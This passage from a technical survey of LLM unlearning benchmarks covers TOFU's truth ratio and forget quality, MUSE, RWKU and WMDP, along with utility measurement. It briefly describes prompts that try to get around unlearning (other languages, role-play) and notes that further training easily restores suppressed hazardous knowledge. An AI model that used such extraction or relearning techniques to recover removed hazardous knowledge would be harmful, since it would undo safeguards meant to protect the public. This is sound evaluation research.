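The exponents correct for answer length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers score lower than short ones even when their tokens are equally likely. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.031 and a ten-token answer 0.001. The fifth root of the first and the tenth root of the second are both 0.5.

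Suppose the question is which instrument an invented author plays. The paraphrased right answer has ten tokens, and the original model gives it a probability of 0.006. Taking the tenth root to adjust for length gives 0.60. The five wrong answers, adjusted the same way, have probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.30. The truth ratio is $0.30/0.60 = 0.5$, so the right answer is more probable than the average wrong one. If unlearning lowers the right answer to 0.40 and raises the average of the wrong ones to 0.38, the ratio rises to 0.95, and the two are almost equally probable.

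Not all papers compute the ratio the same way. *Replay What Matters* (2026) multiplies the wrong answers' probabilities and takes the fifth root instead of averaging them, which would change the 0.5 in this example to 0.43.

In Zhai and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, the original model's truth ratios peak between 0.56 and 0.58, while the retrained model's centre on about 0.9. The original model's ratios are well above zero, even though it has memorised the answers, because most of the words in each answer don't contain the fact. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, show an answer of a dozen words in which only the last two, the name of the genre, contain it. Suppose a 12-token answer ends in a two-token fact, and the model gives each of those two tokens ten times the probability of its wrong counterpart. The right answer is then 100 times as likely as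 the wrong one, but taking the twelfth root to adjust for length gives a truth ratio of 0.68. A modest shift in the ratio can therefore reflect a large change in how strongly the model favours the fact.

Maini and colleagues preferred the truth ratio to the plain probability of the answer because two models retrained with different seeds may give the same answer different probabilities. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that the ratio detects knowledge. The researchers trained 30 models on the facts in the 10% forget set and 30 on similar data without them. Given one random model from each group, the truth ratio ranks the two correctly 95% of the time, the best result among 12 measures, compared with 79% for ROUGE. It did less well on robustness, which is how well a measure's result holds up when researchers compress the unlearned model or train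 it further, scoring 0.59 out of 1.

### From truth ratios to a p-value

Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set. Let $F_u(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_r(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest vertical distance between the two curves,

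$$D = \max_x |F_u(x) - F_r(x)|.$$

If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8 but only 50% of the retrained model's are, $D$ is at least 0.2. The test then computes a p-value, the probability of getting a distance at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. With $n$ questions per model, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

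$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2},$$

which is accurate for small p-values but too high for those near 1.

A low p-value is evidence that the two models differ, but a high one means only that the test found no difference, which may be because there were too few questions. A forget quality of 0.96 doesn't mean that the model has forgotten 96% of the material, or that there is a 96% chance that the two models are the same.

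The number of questions has an enormous effect:

| Forget set | Questions | p-value when $D = 0.2$ | $D$ at which p is about 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

Maini and colleagues consider the models distinguishable when the p-value is below the common threshold of 0.05. A method with a distance of $D = 0.2$ would pass easily on the 1% split but fail on the 10% split, where its p-value would be more than 200,000 times smaller than the threshold, even though the gap between the curves is the same. Scores on different splits are therefore not comparable, and reporting $D$ next to the p-value would make this obvious.

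Maini and colleagues tested the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had never seen any of the fictitious authors, against the retrained models. Its p-value was 0.165 on the 1% split, 0.030 on the 5% split and 0.003 on the 10% split, so a model with nothing to forget fails on the two larger sets. These p-values imply that $D$ was about 0.25, 0.15 and 0.13, so the distance shrank while the score got worse. The remaining difference probably comes from the retain set, from which the retrained models learned how TOFU's answers are usually worded. A low forget quality therefore does not prove that the forget set still influences the model.

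High scores are also a poor basis for ranking methods. If the two models' ratios were independent samples from the same distribution, every p-value between 0 and 1 would be about equally likely, and a perfect method would score below 0.5 about half the time. But TOFU puts the same questions to both models, which makes their ratios more alike and pushes scores up. When Maini and colleagues compared models retrained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, the p-values on forgotten questions ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. Even so, a method that scores 0.9 has not clearly forgotten better than one that scores 0.6.

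The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio belongs to, so, as with forget accuracy, overshooting on some questions can hide incomplete forgetting on others.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Maini and colleagues got poor first results with gradient ascent, two variants that also use the retain set, and training the model to answer "I don't know". On the 1% split, forget quality with Llama-2-7B never exceeded 0.01. On the larger splits, some models scored well but had become useless. After two passes of unlearning, one model's answer about an author's career ended in "running running running". With two of the methods, forget quality rose as the model's general ability collapsed and fell as that ability recovered, so the result depended on when training stopped.

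Scores soon improved, and by mid-2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% split. The table gives more recent figures for Llama-2-7B from Zhai and colleagues, who took the NPO and SimNPO figures from the SimNPO paper. LUNAR redirects the model's activations on questions about the forgotten material towards the activations it has when it cannot answer a question. Nullify, Zhai and colleagues' method, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a correction to the activations while the model reads the question.

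| Method | Forget quality, 5% split | Forget quality, 10% split |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| LUNAR | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Nullify | 0.96 | 0.58 |

All of these scores are above 0.05. Nullify scores much lower on the larger split almost entirely because that split has more questions; its scores correspond to similar distances, 0.050 and 0.055. On the 10% split, Nullify's lead over SimNPO amounts to two or three questions out of 400.

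Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, report very different results for the same methods. They tested 15 methods that change a model's weights, using smaller and newer Llama models. On the 5% split, SimNPO's forget quality with the 1-billion-weight model was about $10^{-13}$, compared with 0.99 in the table. The base models and training settings differ, so a forget quality score is of little use for judging a method apart from the setup that produced it.

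On the 1% split, the 15 methods had only four different scores with that model, ranging from 0.003 to 0.029. The split has 40 questions, so $D$ can only be a multiple of 1/40. The four scores correspond to $D$ values of 16/40, 15/40, 14/40 and 13/40, and a method would have passed at 12/40.

Turani and colleagues' own method, GUARD-IT, compares each question with the forgotten material and, if they are similar, rotates the model's activations away from that material. It scored 0.77 and 0.92 on the 1% split with the two smaller models, but 0.0014 and 0.0043 on the 5% split. Only two versions of NPO passed on the 5% split, both on the smallest model and both with a large loss of general ability.

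GUARD-IT and Nullify leave the model's weights unchanged, so switching them off restores the original model. A system can therefore have a forget quality of 0.92 or 0.96 while all of the training influence remains in its weights. This is possible because forget quality is defined by comparing only the probabilities that the running system gives to certain answers.

Forget quality does detect the crudest kind of suppression. Turani and colleagues kept GUARD-IT's filter but replaced the rotation with an instruction to decline the question. On the 1% split with the smallest model, forget quality fell from 0.77 to 0.003, because the instruction barely changed the probability of the correct answers.

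Forget quality is less reliable with broken models. Maini and colleagues warned that a model producing gibberish might assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers and so pass. In their check, a model with random weights failed badly, with a p-value of about $10^{-19}$ on the 10% split. But in Turani and colleagues' tests, one method scored 0.58 on the 1% split with the 3-billion-weight model, although much of its output was gibberish. Because a broken model might pass, TOFU also reports model utility, a separate score for what the model can still do.

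A model can also pass the forget quality test and still reveal the facts it was supposed to forget. When Zhai and colleagues asked the Nullify system plain questions about the forgotten authors, 25% of its replies contained the exact fact, compared with 8.5% for the retrained model and 97.5% for the original. The truth ratio is based on the probabilities a model assigns to certain prepared sentences, and the text it generates can be quite different from those sentences.

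Tuning raises the scores further, because the highest of many p-values is high partly by chance. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which reports state-of-the-art forget quality on the 10% split, plots the models with the highest product of forget quality and model utility. Zhai and colleagues chose the strength of their correction that gave the highest forget quality on the 5% split.

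### Using TOFU without the retrained model

Some recent papers, such as *TULIP* (2026), keep the original definition of forget quality. Others use TOFU's questions but drop the comparison with the retrained model, and count forgetting as successful when the model's answers overlap little with the reference answers or when the reference answers have become improbable. Yoon and colleagues name two papers from 2025 that do this, and argue that the benchmark then measures suppression instead of unlearning.

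A model that knows nothing about an author still scores above zero on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, because it repeats words from the question, uses common phrasing and sometimes guesses right. On the 10% split, Llama-2-7B retrained without the forget set has a ROUGE of 0.39. Unlearning aims to match that retrained model, so a method that reduces ROUGE to zero has lowered it too far.

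*Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists the retrained model among its results but doesn't use it to compute the forgetting score. The score is the harmonic mean of three numbers: one minus the probability of the reference answer, one minus ROUGE, and the truth ratio. A harmonic mean is an average that stays low if any of its parts is low. The last column below shows this score calculated from Zhai and colleagues' figures for the 10% split.

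| Model | ROUGE on forget set | Forget quality | Score without the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | below 0.01 | 0.88 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.02 | below 0.01 | 0.54 |
| SimNPO | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Nullify | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Gradient ascent ranks first, although its model utility is zero, and the retrained model ranks second to last among the models that have forgotten anything. Yu and colleagues also combine their score with model utility, which would put gradient ascent at the bottom. But SimNPO has the same model utility as the retrained model, 0.62, so it would still rank above the model it is supposed to imitate.

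Overlap alone can overstate forgetting. The "I don't know" model's outputs barely overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE 0.02), but the model still assigns those answers a length-corrected probability of 0.63, compared with 0.16 for the retrained model.

Other scores have the same tendency. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) treats higher values as better on "forget efficacy", a combined score that *KUDA* (2026) attributes to Yuan and colleagues. On the 1% split, it reports 75 for a version of gradient ascent, which cut model utility to 36, and 59 for a version of NPO, which kept utility at 68. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) scores methods on rejecting the question. Its own method gets 5.65 on the 1% split, and no other method gets more than 0.05. A model retrained on the other authors would probably also get close to zero, because it has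 learned to answer such questions rather than reject them.

Forgetting much more than the retrained model also makes the forgotten data easier to identify. Dorna and colleagues tested gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. It scored 0.97 on their measure of forgetting, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model. But it scored 0.003 out of 1 on privacy, which they tested with membership inference, because its behaviour on the forgotten questions was so unlike the retrained model's.

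Overlap can still be useful if researchers compare it with the retrained model's value. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does this with ROUGE on TOFU, counting a method as better the closer the two values are.

### What invented facts leave out

TOFU controls the data by training the model in a rather artificial way. Fine-tuning covers each author in 20 short answers, repeated five times within a few hundred steps at the end of training. In pretraining, a real person's details may appear in many documents, in different words and next to facts about other people, mixed in with all the other training data. Maini and colleagues call the restriction to fine-tuning a limitation by design. Success on TOFU is therefore only weak evidence that a method could remove something a model learned in pretraining.

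The task is also easier than handling a real deletion request because the benchmark supplies the exact forget and retain sets. A model's operator would first have to find every passage that mentions the person, and might no longer have the rest of the training data. Each of the three standard forget sets includes all the data on its authors, so TOFU doesn't test whether a method can remove one fact about a person and keep the others.

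The assumption that models have not been trained on text about TOFU's fictitious authors may also weaken with time. The dataset has been public since 2024, and researchers now run the benchmark on much newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 in Turani and colleagues' tests. If such a model's pretraining text included TOFU's questions, fine-tuning it on the retain set would no longer produce a model free of the forget set's influence. Forget quality would then reward matching a reference model that could already answer some of the questions.

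## Benchmarks for memorised text, real-world facts and hazardous knowledge

TOFU's invented authors let researchers control exactly what a model has learned, but real unlearning requests usually concern published text, real people or dangerous subjects, which MUSE, RWKU and WMDP cover respectively. In MUSE, as in TOFU, researchers first fine-tune the model on the material, so they can also train a model without it. Dorna and colleagues note that RWKU and WMDP use models as their developers released them. Those models learned the material during pretraining, and retraining them without it is impractical.

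### MUSE: news articles and the Harry Potter books

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets six criteria for unlearning. Three concern the owner of the data: the model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three concern the company that runs the model, which needs the model to keep its other abilities and unlearning to still work when the forget set is large and when removal requests keep arriving.

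The benchmark has two collections of text, News and Books. News consists of BBC articles from after August 2023. Lee and colleagues divided them at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million, and a held-out set that no model trains on. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. The model should no longer reproduce the text of the novels but should still be able to answer questions about them, such as which spell opens a door.

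For News, the researchers fine-tune Llama-2-7B, which is older than the articles. For Books, they fine-tune a model whose pretraining data did not include the novels.

To measure verbatim memorisation, the tester gives the model the opening of a passage it was meant to forget and uses ROUGE to compare its continuation with the real one. To measure knowledge memorisation, the tester asks the model questions that GPT-4 wrote about the text to be forgotten, and scores the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers. Utility is the same overlap score on questions about the retain set.

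The privacy score uses a membership attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least probable tokens in a passage. The tester computes the AUC, which here is the probability that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out one. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack cannot tell the two kinds apart. The privacy-leakage score compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

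$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(f_u) - \mathrm{AUC}(f_r)}{\mathrm{AUC}(f_r)}.$$

On News, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47. The original model's is almost 0, because passages in the forget set nearly always look more familiar than unseen ones, so its leakage is about $-100\%$. A method that made every passage in the forget set look less familiar than every unseen one would have an AUC of 1 and a leakage of $+113\%$. Either extreme reveals which passages were in the forget set. Lee and colleagues accept scores between $-5\%$ and $5\%$.

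The table shows results on News for six of the eight methods tested. All scores are out of 100 except leakage, which is a percentage. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Who's Harry Potter makes a similar subtraction from the probabilities of the next token.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Leakage | Utility |
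|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO + retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + penalty for drifting from the original | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

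Gradient ascent has by far the best privacy score, but it leaves the model with no utility, which membership tests can miss. The task vector method keeps full utility because it removes practically nothing. NPO with retain-set training stops the model from reciting articles but leaves most of its ability to answer questions about them, which shows why the benchmark scores text and knowledge separately.

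On Books, no method had a leakage score within the accepted range. Who's Harry Potter, a method designed for these novels, reduced the verbatim memorisation score from 99.8 to 18.0 but the knowledge score only from 59.4 to 55.7. Utility is harder to interpret here because the retrained model scores 74.5 and the original only 66.9, so a method that changed nothing would seem to lose a tenth of the model's utility compared with the retrained model.

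Lee and colleagues tested larger requests by enlarging the News forget set in steps to 3.3 million tokens. Utility was lowest at the largest size. They tested successive requests by dividing those 3.3 million tokens into four parts and unlearning them one after another. Utility fell markedly as the requests accumulated. Operators cannot always avoid successive requests by waiting and handling them together. If two people ask for deletion 31 days apart, the GDPR's 30-day limit requires the operator to deal with the first request before the second arrives. Lee and colleagues tracked only utility in both experiments, so the results do not show whether material from the first request stayed forgotten after the fourth.

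Successive requests are still a weak point. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) rescales all six criteria so that higher is better, and in its News results each of the seven established methods scores lowest on successive requests, between 0.43 and 0.60.

Privacy scores have improved more. Zhai and colleagues report that Nullify has a leakage of −5.2% on News, compared with 109% for NPO and 73% for SimNPO. *GROM* (2026), which edits a few late layers of the network without gradient training, reports −3.8%. Nullify's figure applies only while its correction is switched on, and leakage is about −99% without it.

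Even a leakage of zero is limited evidence of privacy. Like balanced accuracy, the AUC can hide a few badly exposed passages. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) cautions against treating current methods' results on this score, or on TOFU's forget quality, as privacy guarantees that hold across random seeds. *PrivUn* (2026) objects that membership tests don't measure whether someone can get personal details out of the model, which is what people who want their details removed mainly need to know. It therefore tests whether attacks on an unlearned model can recover personal details that appeared in a collection of company emails.

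### RWKU: facts about famous people

In *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) ask a model to forget one of 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. They chose people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages so that most language models would know about them.

The benchmark supplies only the model and the person's name, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues left these out because nobody could find all the many documents containing facts about a famous person, and because handing over sensitive text for unlearning could itself cause a leak. Most unlearning methods need text to train on, so Jin and colleagues had the original model write passages about the person and used those as a substitute forget set. This generally worked better than using the person's Wikipedia page, perhaps because the generated text is closer to what the model has memorised.

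The benchmark has 13,131 test items about the 200 people:

- 3,268 sentences from Wikipedia with a blank to fill in
- 2,879 ordinary questions
- 6,984 questions that try to get around the unlearning, for example by asking in another language, having the model play a role, or describing the person and asking for the name

A further 11,379 items test neighbouring facts the model should retain. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Other tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and fluency.

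Each score below is the ROUGE overlap between Llama-3 8B's answers and the correct answers, averaged over 100 people, with each person unlearned separately.

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Attacks | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
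| Training to say "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

The last row is good evidence that a low score on questions can come from learning to refuse. The model declines most questions about the person but still fills in the blanks nearly as well as before. The lowest scores come from an instruction in the prompt, which leaves every weight unchanged. The instruction also reduces neighbouring knowledge more than the other three methods do, and it had much less effect on Phi-3, a smaller model.

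Forgetting many people at once is harder. When Jin and colleagues tested groups of 10 to 50 people, gradient ascent began to ruin the model at 30, and NPO could not make the model forget them without harming its other knowledge. Training the model to refuse remained fairly stable.

A low score on RWKU shows that the model gives fewer right answers to the benchmark's prompts, but not why. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) trained models with four rewards for forgetting a person. All four lowered the RWKU score, but in separate tests some of the models gave broad answers that revealed little and others refused almost everything. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) keeps RWKU's own scores mainly for comparison with earlier work and relies on a language model to judge the answers.

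Scores for different models are also hard to compare. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama-3 could answer, and before any unlearning Phi-3 scored 51.8 overall, while Llama-3 scored 79.6.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) notes that TOFU's forget quality cannot be computed here without a retrained model. The paper chooses each method's settings with a score that combines model utility with how little of the forgotten answers the model reproduces, so at equal utility, less reproduction always scores better. Yoon and colleagues conclude that RWKU measures how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

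### WMDP: hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that experts wrote at a cost of over $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current version has 3,668, according to Koh and colleagues, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

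Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would help people who want to cause harm, so the questions cover knowledge close to it, such as background that someone would need first. To check this approach, Li and colleagues tested models on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the dangerous ones, at least in biology.

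A model without the relevant knowledge can only guess, which gives 25% accuracy on average with four options. The goal is to bring accuracy down to that level. A score far below it, such as 5%, would be a bad sign, because the model would need information about the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

A broken model also scores about 25% on WMDP, for instance by answering "A" every time, so researchers test general knowledge too, usually with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The goal is to reduce the WMDP score to chance without changing the MMLU score.

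Li and colleagues also introduced the method now known as RMU. They gave it biology papers and computer security documents to forget and Wikipedia text to retain. They left out the benchmark questions because they wanted the model to lose knowledge beyond the test items. RMU pushes the model's activations in a random direction, whereas the original version, CUT, used a direction found by comparing prompts that address the model as a novice with prompts that address it as an expert. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the safety benefit was worth the loss of general ability.

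The table shows their result alongside a more recent one from *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), which proposes a method called NSRU. NSRU trains the model to give prepared safe answers and protects other knowledge by restricting changes to the model's weights. The 2026 tests treat biology and computer security as separate unlearning tasks, so each method has two MMLU scores.

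| Test | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, before unlearning | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| 2024, RMU | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| 2026, before unlearning | 63.6% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| 2026, RMU | 24.7% | 26.6% | 23.0% and 23.0% |
| 2026, NPO | 24.7% | 24.9% | 23.3% and 25.8% |
| 2026, NSRU | 27.3% | 27.7% | 56.5% and 57.5% |

The 2024 result on the Zephyr-7B model was the first to come near the target. None of the older methods that Li and colleagues tried brought the biology score below 45%. On the larger Yi-34B, RMU lowered the biology score from 76.3% to 30.9% and the MMLU score by 3.9 points.

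Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, harmless subjects closely related to the ones it was made to forget. It kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science. The forgetting was also easily reversed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a little further training restored about 28 points of accuracy to a Zephyr model that RMU had brought close to chance.

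The models unlearned with RMU and NPO collapsed in the 2026 tests, although their WMDP results alone look excellent. RMU's MMLU score is exactly 22.95% after both runs, as one would expect if the model gave the same letter to every question. RMU kept MMLU at 57% in 2024, so the settings are more likely to have caused the collapse than the method itself.

Small differences near 25% mean little, because guessing on all 1,273 questions gives a score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of cases. NSRU's biology score is just inside this range, and the 2024 score of 29.3% is outside it.

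### When a lower score is not a better one

On MUSE, as on TOFU, a score of zero would be too low. The retrained model scores 33.1 on questions about the forgotten news, probably in part because some retained articles report the same events. The retrained model for Books, which learned the plots from the fan wiki, scores 28.9.

The ranking depends on the target. Gradient ascent has the best knowledge score on News if lower is better, followed by Who's Harry Potter at 21.2. Gradient difference, at 31.0, is better than both if the target is closeness to the retrained model, as it is for Zhai and colleagues. But its leakage of 108% shows that it behaves quite differently from a retrained model on the forgotten articles, so matching the retrained model on one score is not enough.

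MUSE and RWKU differ in how they treat a high loss on forgotten text. RWKU includes membership tests based on the model's loss, and Jin and colleagues want the loss on text about the forgotten person to be clearly higher than on other text the model has trained on. When they used gradient ascent with Wikipedia pages, that loss rose from 227 to 1,641, while the loss on the other text rose from 230 to 766. The first figure counts as successful forgetting under RWKU but would probably count as leakage under MUSE. Without a retrained model for comparison, RWKU can't be used to determine when the loss is high enough.

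For WMDP, 25% is the score of a model that guesses blindly, but there are several reasons why a model retrained without the forget set could score higher:

- Some of the questions are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) sampled 128 computer security questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. If a model guesses on the other 108 and keeps its original 58% accuracy on the 20, it scores $(0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20)/128$, or about 30%. If it knows all 20, it scores 37%.
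- The forget set doesn't contain all the answers. *SHRED* (2026) searched the supplied documents for the longer words in each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security ones, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model that never trained on these documents could have learned the answers elsewhere.
- The options give hints. Always choosing the longest one scores 46% on the biology questions, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found.

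Researchers still disagree on how to score the benchmark. In the tests of NSRU, accuracy closer to 25% counts as better, while Yu and colleagues and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) treat lower accuracy as better.

Whether an unlearned model should score lower on the forgotten material than a model retrained without it depends on the purpose. When the aim is to protect a private person, a lower score is a mistake because it can reveal that the person asked for deletion. A publisher has little reason to object if the model reproduces less of a novel than a retrained model would. A developer worried about weapons may want the model to retain less hazardous knowledge than retraining would leave, and then has to decide how much related science to give up. The developer still needs to know how a retrained model would score, because otherwise a low score could mean lost knowledge,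 a damaged model or a model that has merely stopped answering.

### Filtered pretraining as the missing reference

For hazardous knowledge, a developer can get something close to a retrained model by leaving the relevant documents out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on all the data and the others on filtered versions.

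The filter used key terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's biology papers. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final training stage. A milder version passed flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those trained on filtered data repeated a little of it.

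O'Brien and colleagues also changed the test because the answer options contained hints. They kept 868 multiple-choice questions that three other language models could not answer from the options alone. For 1,076 questions, they used a cloze test, which leaves the options out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusted for length.

The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze test, with no apparent loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models treated by circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. The models with circuit breaking scored slightly higher than the filtered ones on the cloze test but slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions, even though the filtered models had never seen the flagged documents. The lower score therefore looks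 like interference with answering, although a ranking by lowest score would count it as better forgetting.

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models had never learned the answers, but they did well because they could find them in the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the answer was in the prompt. This failure may be an advantage for safety, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking. But it goes further than unlearning should, since a model retrained without the hazardous data could still use the abstract to answer.

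O'Brien and colleagues released the models and suggest using them to test unlearning methods. A researcher can apply a method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one, question by question, much as in TOFU. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) trains Zephyr-7B to imitate a filtered model's answers to biology prompts, then compares the resulting model with Li and colleagues' released RMU model on the cloze test.

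Measuring the effect of data filtering requires comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) observes that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed with them, so its scores cannot show how much the filtering lowered them.

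How well a filtered model serves as a reference depends on its filter. A strict filter also removes harmless biology, so the reference may lack knowledge that an unlearned model should keep, while a loose filter lets relevant text through. *DETER* (2026) notes that models can keep learning about the unwanted subject from the remaining documents even after sophisticated filtering. It therefore adds suppression during pretraining, which may be safer but takes the model further from what retraining alone would produce.

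*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. It trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data with either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens removed, then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. RMU therefore comes fairly close to retraining on document-filtered data but falls far short of retraining on token-filtered data.

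How fast a model relearns may depend on more than the information it lacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) finds that rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it relearns without changing any of its outputs, and questions whether filtering alone explains the slow recovery of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Comparing models' answers before any further training avoids this problem.

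The reference also applies only to models trained with the same recipe. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and did not try to match the best models of its size. Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and the other released models that researchers use for WMDP have no counterpart trained on filtered data.

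## How retained utility is measured

A method can get almost any forgetting score by damaging the model, so benchmarks also test what the model can still do. Some tests use questions close to the forgotten material, and others use unrelated questions.

### From the retain set to general ability

The closest questions are about the retain set itself, such as TOFU's remaining invented authors. A little further away are related subjects that the model learned elsewhere, such as real authors. General tests like MMLU cover knowledge unconnected with the request, and fluency tests check whether the model still writes coherent text. Few benchmarks test all of these:

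| Benchmark | Retain set | Related knowledge | General ability | Fluency or conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts | – |
| MUSE | Retained news, or the Harry Potter fan wiki | – | – | – |
| RWKU | – | Neighbouring facts | Knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness | Fluency |
| WMDP | – | MMLU subjects such as virology and computer security | All of MMLU | MT-Bench |
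| Who's Harry Potter | – | – | HellaSwag, OpenBookQA | – |

MT-Bench grades conversations out of ten. HellaSwag tests common sense, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

Damage tends to be worst near the forgotten material. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of TOFU's fictional authors from Llama-2-7B, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell sharply on the retain set, fell less on real authors, and barely changed on world facts.

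An average over many subjects can hide a large loss in one of them. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearning with RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Because virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects, a loss of that size lowers an equally weighted average by less than half a point.

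Some losses, however, are expected even when unlearning works. A model retrained without papers on dangerous viruses might also do worse in virology. Thaker and colleagues point out that if questions in the retain test depend on the forgotten data, successful unlearning should lower the score. The retrained model's score is therefore the right target, as it is for forgetting.

Many benchmarks also test utility on the same retain-set examples that the method trained on. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, study this problem in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. A model may recognise the photographs of Tokyo Tower used in unlearning but not a photograph from another angle. Their benchmark, GEMMU, therefore holds out some examples from both the forget set and the retain set during unlearning. In a representative case, the model did better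 on the retain examples it had trained on than on held-out ones, and worse on the forget examples it had trained on than on held-out ones. Testing only on the trained examples would therefore overstate both retained utility and forgetting.

Chew and colleagues also argue that benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts understate the loss of utility. They prove that a model can unlearn such facts without losing utility, because the operator can restore the weights from before fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, they prove under certain assumptions that forgetting always removes some other knowledge too. The first result is only partly reassuring, because restoring the earlier weights in TOFU would also erase what the model learned about the authors in the retain set.

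### TOFU's model utility

TOFU's model utility combines nine numbers. Maini and colleagues take three measures on each of three question sets: the retain set, real authors and world facts. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

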